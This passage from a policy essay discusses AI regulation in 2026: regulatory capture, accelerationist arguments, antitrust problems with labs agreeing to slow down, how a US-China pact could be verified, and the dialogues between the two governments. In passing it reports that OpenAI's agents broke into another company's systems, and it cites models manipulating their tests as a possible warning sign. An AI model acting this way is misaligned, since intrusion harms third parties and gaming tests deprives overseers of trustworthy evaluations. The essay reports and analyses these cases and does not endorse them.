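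Companies also gain influence because regulators need their expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely, and AI meets them all: the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Hassabis has proposed a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund, because testing large models takes expensive staff and a great deal of compute. Musk would let competitors review each other's models for a week or two. According to Huamani, Satya Nadella of Microsoft objected that "a handful of entities" should not control the process.

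Outside experts are not always independent either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a well-known article calling for AI policy based on scientific evidence, and found that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

### The accelerationists

Marc Andreessen makes a version of the capture argument in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrows the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers profited from the ban by selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen compares the Baptists to people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers to chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI suppliers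 and kept everyone else out. He thinks that when these two groups support the same restrictions, the bootleggers usually get what they want.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told a Senate forum in December 2023 that "incumbent behemoths" would exploit licensing at the expense of start-ups. He also said in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that the AI industry had solved the problem of explaining how models reach their answers, but researchers still can't fully explain this. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, so it has its own reasons to play down the risks.

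Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic, helped start "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. The movement wants civilisation to keep growing by finding and using more energy. Verdon thinks a government or small group with sole control of powerful AI would be more dangerous than the technology itself. Amodei shares part of this fear. One of his "nightmare scenarios" is an authoritarian government using AI to gain permanent military superiority, so he wants to keep chips from such governments.

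Accelerationists also say that delay costs lives. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, and an agreement delays it by one year. Suppose too that the delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people. The delay saves as many lives as it costs, on average, if it lowers that probability by

1 million / 8 billion = 0.0125 per cent, or 1 in 8,000.

Someone who opposes delaying AI because the delay would lead to deaths has to believe that it would reduce the risk from AI by too little to make up for those deaths. Andreessen believes this, since he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. The claim that delay leads to deaths therefore can't settle the argument without an estimate of the risk. A delay that didn't make AI any safer would still do only harm.

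### The antitrust fight

In his September 2026 plan, Amodei asks rival labs to agree to limit their progress, which raises a problem under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, they can charge more for each loaf. Labs that agree to release better models more slowly might gain in the same way.

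Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, told the labs to slow down if they wanted to and to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected an approval process that would replace product liability, which lets people sue over harm from a product (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts usually act after the harm, and no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

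Sacks also said that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the labs to agree not to build it. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Whatever its merits, the suit shows that the labs' worry about antitrust law is not just a pretext.

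Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who want each company to set its own pace, have a commercial stake in the question. Meta is trying to catch up with the leaders, and Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

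Opponents of monopoly usually want more regulation than Sacks does, but they agree with him about the exemption. Hanley and Rao propose their structure for safety talks as a stopgap until Washington provides "real leadership". The writer Cory Doctorow goes further in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026), arguing that a moratorium could rescue the companies' owners. He says that AI companies lose money on every new customer and lose more with each generation of models. If he is right, an agreement to stop would spare them the cost of the next generation.

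A narrower arrangement, in which labs share test results or incident reports without agreeing on release dates, might avoid most of these objections. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion. Such sharing would not let labs set a common limit on how fast they develop AI, which would still require either an antitrust exemption or a government limit.

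### Are companies capturing AI policy?

Research on AI policy suggests that companies have a lot of influence but often use it to weaken rules. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen of them said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. These are experts' opinions rather than measurements, and the interviews predate the labs' calls for pacing.

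Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by classifying the ways companies and governments capture AI policy. Companies most often justified this capture by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that the national interest is at stake. Opponents of AI controls use all three arguments.

Campaign spending also shows a divided industry. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disagreed about state law. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill with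 independent tests every six months and civil penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without them.

The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued that the standard model of regulatory capture does not explain the calls for a slowdown. His co-blogger Cowen (2026) agrees in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* and thinks rivalry explains more. He argues that Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe the world would be safer if their own company won, and that none trusts the others. On this view, they mean what they say about the danger, even though their proposals also suit their interests. The columnist Timothy Carney avoids the word "capture" for a different reason. He says in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) that big business has no need to capture rules it created.

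We can't tell whether the warnings are true from the motives of the companies that make them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, an embarrassment OpenAI had no commercial reason to invent. LeCun's company and Ng's investment fund may likewise benefit from open AI, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Motives are more useful for judging the details of a rule, such as who writes the tests and who is exempt, because a company with a stake in the rule can turn those details to its advantage even when the danger is real.

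### Newcomers and leaders

The American airline industry is a classic case of regulatory capture. For 40 years the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly major routes, and it never approved a new trunk carrier, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). This protected existing airlines from new competitors. Requiring every AI developer to get a licence before training a model could protect the leading AI companies in the same way, and so could a recall duty that only closed models can meet. LeCun and Ng objected to rules of this kind, and their argument is strongest against them.

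A speed limit on the leading labs, by contrast, would shrink their lead. If they were four months ahead and slowed to half their usual speed while their followers carried on as before, the followers would gain half a month every month and catch up after eight months. In practice it would take longer, because some followers learn by distilling the leaders' models. If the limit applied to everyone at the frontier, followers could catch up with the leaders but not overtake them. The leaders would lose their advantage but save on compute, the benefit Doctorow suspects they want.

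The leading companies would gain much more from a speed limit if the government also held back the companies behind them. Amodei wants to limit the pace of frontier development while keeping export controls and policing distillation. He has security reasons for this, but the combination would also protect Anthropic from its cheapest competitors. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore stronger against his whole programme than against the speed limit alone.

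*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that governments should stop frontier development but need not ban open weights, because developers outside the leading labs lack the compute for recursive self-improvement. This policy would put the burden on the leading labs, the companies now accused of seeking protection. The author works for a company that serves open-weight models.

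### Countries with and without

Countries have made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1998, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called its division between five nuclear powers and everyone else "nuclear apartheid". All five still have arsenals, despite their promise to negotiate towards disarmament. A separate treaty to ban nuclear weapons won the votes of 122 states in 2017, but none of the five has joined it.

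Critics complain that AI controls would let the United States and China decide what everyone else may use. Ng warned in 2023 that barriers to open source would make it harder for other nations to catch up. The American order of June 2026 showed that a government can cut foreigners off from a closed model at short notice.

Many governments depend on open weights to build their own AI. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, counted 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of these are language models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the researchers who made the count, reports that 40 of the 50 disclose how they were built. Of those 40, 19 adapt an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both, so more than half rely at least partly on a model that someone else released.

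China has supplied many of the best open-weight models, but it may share less in future. In October 2026 Beijing announced draft export controls, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes as a possible shift in China's long-standing policy. Governments could keep the copies they already have, but these would fall further behind newer models each year.

LeCun's answer is Project Tapestry, in which institutions in many countries would train a shared model. Each would keep its own data and computers and send the others only numerical updates to the model. This would reduce dependence on the two powers, but spreading a training run across many sites would also make the run harder for an inspectorate to measure.

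An AI agreement that divides countries in this way could deprive the excluded ones of more than the nuclear treaty does, because few countries wanted a bomb but nearly all want AI for hospitals, schools and businesses. The nuclear treaty gives its members a right to civil technology, whereas a US-led forum like Altman's could withdraw access to AI. Poorer countries would have more reason to accept an agreement if it guaranteed them access and limited the leaders' models from the start, instead of promising restraint later.

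## Would the United States and China keep an agreement?

An agreement that limited the leading AI developers would have to bind the United States and China, and no court or police force could enforce it against either of them. Each government would comply only while it believed the other was complying too. Each would also have to detect cheating before the cheater gained an irreversible advantage.

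### The problem of inspection

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, although both would save money, because of a problem with inspections. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal where a country keeps its weapons and how to defeat them, and often no level of inspection can do the first without the second. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government feared that inspections would help the United States attack it, and American intelligence did use the UN inspections to eavesdrop on his security services.

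The dilemma is worse for AI than for missiles because a model is a file, and an inspector with access to its weights could copy the whole model.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose two tests of whether states can control a technology. The first is whether an inspector can tell military from civilian use. A satellite can count missile silos, for example, so nobody has to look inside them. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces, since this determines how many other secrets an inspector would see. Uranium enrichment does badly on the first test because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. It does well on the second because an enrichment plant does little else, so inspectors would learn few other secrets.

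Vaynman and Volpe say a technology that fails both tests is in a "dead zone" for arms control, and they put AI there in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A model that plans routes for a delivery company can plan them for an army. A large data centre may also hold bank records, trade secrets and military work on neighbouring machines.

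A limit on all large training runs would cover both civilian and military models, so inspectors wouldn't need to distinguish between them. They would have to tell training apart from ordinary use, however, which they can't do by counting chips. The limit would also cost the civilian economy more than a ban on particular weapons would.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would make military systems recognisable through watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols. Companies would join to win government business and avoid being shut out of markets. These features would give inspectors something to look for, but a government would run a secret military project on unmarked machines, so inspectors would still have to search those.

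### How likely must detection be?

Suppose two rivals agree to hold back. The following made-up scores show how good each outcome is for one of them:

- Both keep the agreement: 3
- Both race: 1
- It cheats and the other side doesn't notice: 5
- It cheats and the other side notices, so both go back to racing: 1

If *p* is the probability of detection, cheating is worth on average

1 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

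If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 5 − 4*p* on average. Restraint, worth 3, is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 50 per cent. If undetected cheating is worth 11 instead of 5, the average becomes 11 − 10*p*, and restraint is better only when *p* is above 80 per cent.

False alarms also raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest party one time in five and the accusation restarts the race, keeping the agreement is worth only 2.6. In the first version of the example, the chance of detection would then have to exceed 60 per cent. Detecting a cheat too late is no better than missing it, so an inspectorate that catches nine cheats in ten, but half of them too late, has an effective detection rate of 45 per cent.

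Researchers disagree about how much a secret lead is worth. A 2026 study by Chatham House, a think tank in London, describes the goal of the race as an advantage that rivals could not match, which would put its value closer to 11 than to 5. In the collection edited for RAND, James Fearon doubts that advanced AI would give anyone such an advantage over a nuclear power. A surprise attack would have to destroy nearly all the other side's weapons without a realistic rehearsal, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so fear of a decisive lead could cause a conflict even if such a lead is impossible.

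Fear of the technology itself has the opposite effect. If both governments thought that racing in secret might end in losing control of AI, and so valued secret racing at only 3.5, a detection rate above 20 per cent would be enough. Whether they would keep an agreement therefore depends on how dangerous their leaders think AI is, as well as on how reliably inspectors can detect cheating.

### What the sceptics reject

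Some critics reject only the nuclear model. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, point out that bombs need special materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is mostly software with many uses. They would prefer to test AI products before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. They also suggest an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to collect evidence, or a larger role for the UN agency that sets telecommunications standards. In 2023 they saw no hard evidence of catastrophic risk from AI. That position is harder to hold after the events of 2026, but their point about materials still holds.

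Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued similarly in 2025 that nuclear nonproliferation is the wrong framework for a general-purpose technology. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts part of the nuclear comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model that may harm millions. But a released model causes harm later, through the people who use it. Gibbons wants the US government to have more time to deal with the dangers, so she doesn't argue for speed.

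McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, reject binding limits but think talks are wise. They argue that a government would probably need deep access to its rivals' models, data and code to check compliance, and that the rivals would refuse. They expect states to break their promises when their security or prosperity is at stake, and other countries to use American restraint to catch up with or overtake the United States. They cite China's refusal to sign even a non-binding text on military AI as evidence of its attitude.

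In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg oppose every form of AI arms control. They say Beijing wants a treaty because it is behind and intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would enforce the treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody enforced it in China, and they cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They would have the United States deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise, which would not require China's consent, and they cite estimates that these chokepoints could last five to ten years. By their own account, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article that calls verification almost impossible.

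Their two main claims are in tension. They say that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, talent or electricity, but they want Washington to control many of the same inputs tightly enough to hold China back. The claims don't contradict each other outright, because stopping a chip at the border is easier than finding out what it computes. But the sales records and chip tracking needed to keep chips from China would also help inspectors. They also contrast law-abiding democracies with cheating autocracies, which leaves out open withdrawal. The American exit from the Iran nuclear deal was a withdrawal rather than cheating, but a government deciding whether to bind itself has to worry about both.

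Chatham House doubts that an agreement is possible now, but doesn't reject the idea. It says that the United States has no incentive to limit its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept outsiders looking at confidential model weights and training processes. In its study, Chatham House expects serious international governance only after a crisis, once doing nothing is worse for governments than cooperating.

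### What inspectors could check

The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms agreements while each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted where each side could put large radars. In 1983 American satellites found a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later and then dismantled the radar. Both sceptics and supporters of an AI agreement can cite this case, because the Soviet Union broke the treaty and was caught. But the radar was a huge building that stood unused for years, and AI offers few targets that would be as easy to detect in time.

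An agreement would be easiest to verify at the largest data centres. Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written in 2025 during the bombing of Iran, that computing supplies are easier to monitor than nuclear ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Brundage thinks an inspectorate could track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, since each requires billions of dollars. Tracking the top hundred would be much harder, and the top thousand harder still.

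The usefulness of the IAEA's methods varies from one to the next:

| Method | How well it would work on AI |
|---|---|
| Accounts of nuclear material | Inspectors could count chips, but chips aren't used up and show no outward sign of past work |
| Seals and cameras | They could reveal that chips had left a site, but not what the chips were computing |
| Swabs for traces of uranium or plutonium | Computing leaves no residue to collect |
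| Satellite images | Power and cooling equipment gives away large sites, but not their exact capacity |
| Visits to undeclared sites | They would help with large buildings but less with rented computing power |

Satellites can observe data centres without anyone's permission, which avoids Coe and Vaynman's dilemma, but they allow only rough estimates. For example, Epoch AI's upper estimate for the Chinese data centre at Horinger was about four times its lower one. A country that cheated could hide a great deal of computing power within that range.

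In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker compared possible AI treaties with three types of nuclear agreement. He cautiously concluded that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI development would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled. The preparation includes inventing affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing secrets. Such methods would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy, but both governments would have to trust the checking equipment, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

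Even good inspection leaves what Brundage calls a "last mile" problem. Outsiders largely agreed about Iran's enriched uranium, but the United States and Israel reportedly disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. Similarly, AI inspectors might know about every large data centre and still miss a company switching off a safety feature that slowed its research.

A violation of an AI agreement might leave very little time to respond. The Iran deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which left time for diplomacy. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours or even seconds, though others may take months. He still supports an IAEA for AI, because nearly everyone wants to avoid rogue AI and biological attacks and would benefit from shared minimum standards. He hopes AI auditors could help with the fastest changes,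 but says nobody knows whether they can.

### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks waiting for trust is a mistake. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), she argues that the two governments need to agree only about catastrophic risks and could still disagree about censorship, surveillance and military use.

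She would have the governments agree in advance on warning signs rather than on a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. These signs could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, or a sudden jump in computing power. If the signs showed that dangerous abilities were arriving faster than safeguards, developers would have to slow or pause specified work before the abilities appeared.

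Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and the penalty heavy enough, that complying is the better choice. In the earlier example, if sanctions left a caught cheat with −3 instead of 1, restraint would be the better choice at any detection rate above 25 per cent. With the larger prize of 11, the threshold would fall from 80 per cent to about 57. But the penalty has to be believable, and it is hard to think of one that the United States and China could impose on each other without great harm to themselves.

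Most of her warning signs are also visible only from inside a company. A satellite may show a jump in computing power, but only the developer knows how much of its research is done by AI. Amodei's embedded evaluators could see this, but Wagman says they would solve the problem inside a lab, not between rival states. Each government would have to believe evaluators in the other country's labs, in cities such as San Francisco and Hangzhou.

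### What the two governments have agreed

The Trump administration has consistently opposed a central authority over AI. At the UN in September 2025, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected international control of AI. China's foreign ministry, by contrast, says publicly that it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

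The two countries have nevertheless begun to talk. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the visit brought AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* expressed more doubt about what the new channels would achieve.

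Signals in September were mixed. On the 13th, the day after Amodei called for pacing, Trump dismissed warnings about AI and said of the contest with China that "whoever wins AI wins". But American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue that month as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi came to Washington on the 24th, and the two sides announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI (which the White House calls "super intelligence") and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from both governments. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

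In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) calls these arrangements confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and may prevent a conflict neither wants. Lonergan distinguishes them from arms control because they don't limit what either country may build and include no verification or enforcement. The Cold War had many such measures, including the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

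A hotline is useful only if both sides answer it. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements about the new channel do not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

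US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange is easier to agree on than a limit because neither side has to give up a model or open a data centre to inspection. It could later give inspectors a common standard.

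Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for coordination on AI's security risks, while Trump told the wider gathering of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could stifle the technology. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major operations on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports Bessent's view that America's technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to limit Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips.

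Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans in charge of military AI extends one that Xi made with President Biden in November 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It counts against the idea that China will sign nothing on military AI, but it would be almost impossible to verify. An officer could use the same software to weigh each strike or to approve hundreds without reading them, and an inspector would have to watch the officer at work to tell which. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will operate.

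By 5 December 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other, but had announced no limit on AI development that either could break. Their record on AI therefore can't show whether they would keep one. Trump objects to limits that might end the United States' lead even if China obeyed them, so Chinese cheating isn't the only obstacle. China has asked for cooperation, but its account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
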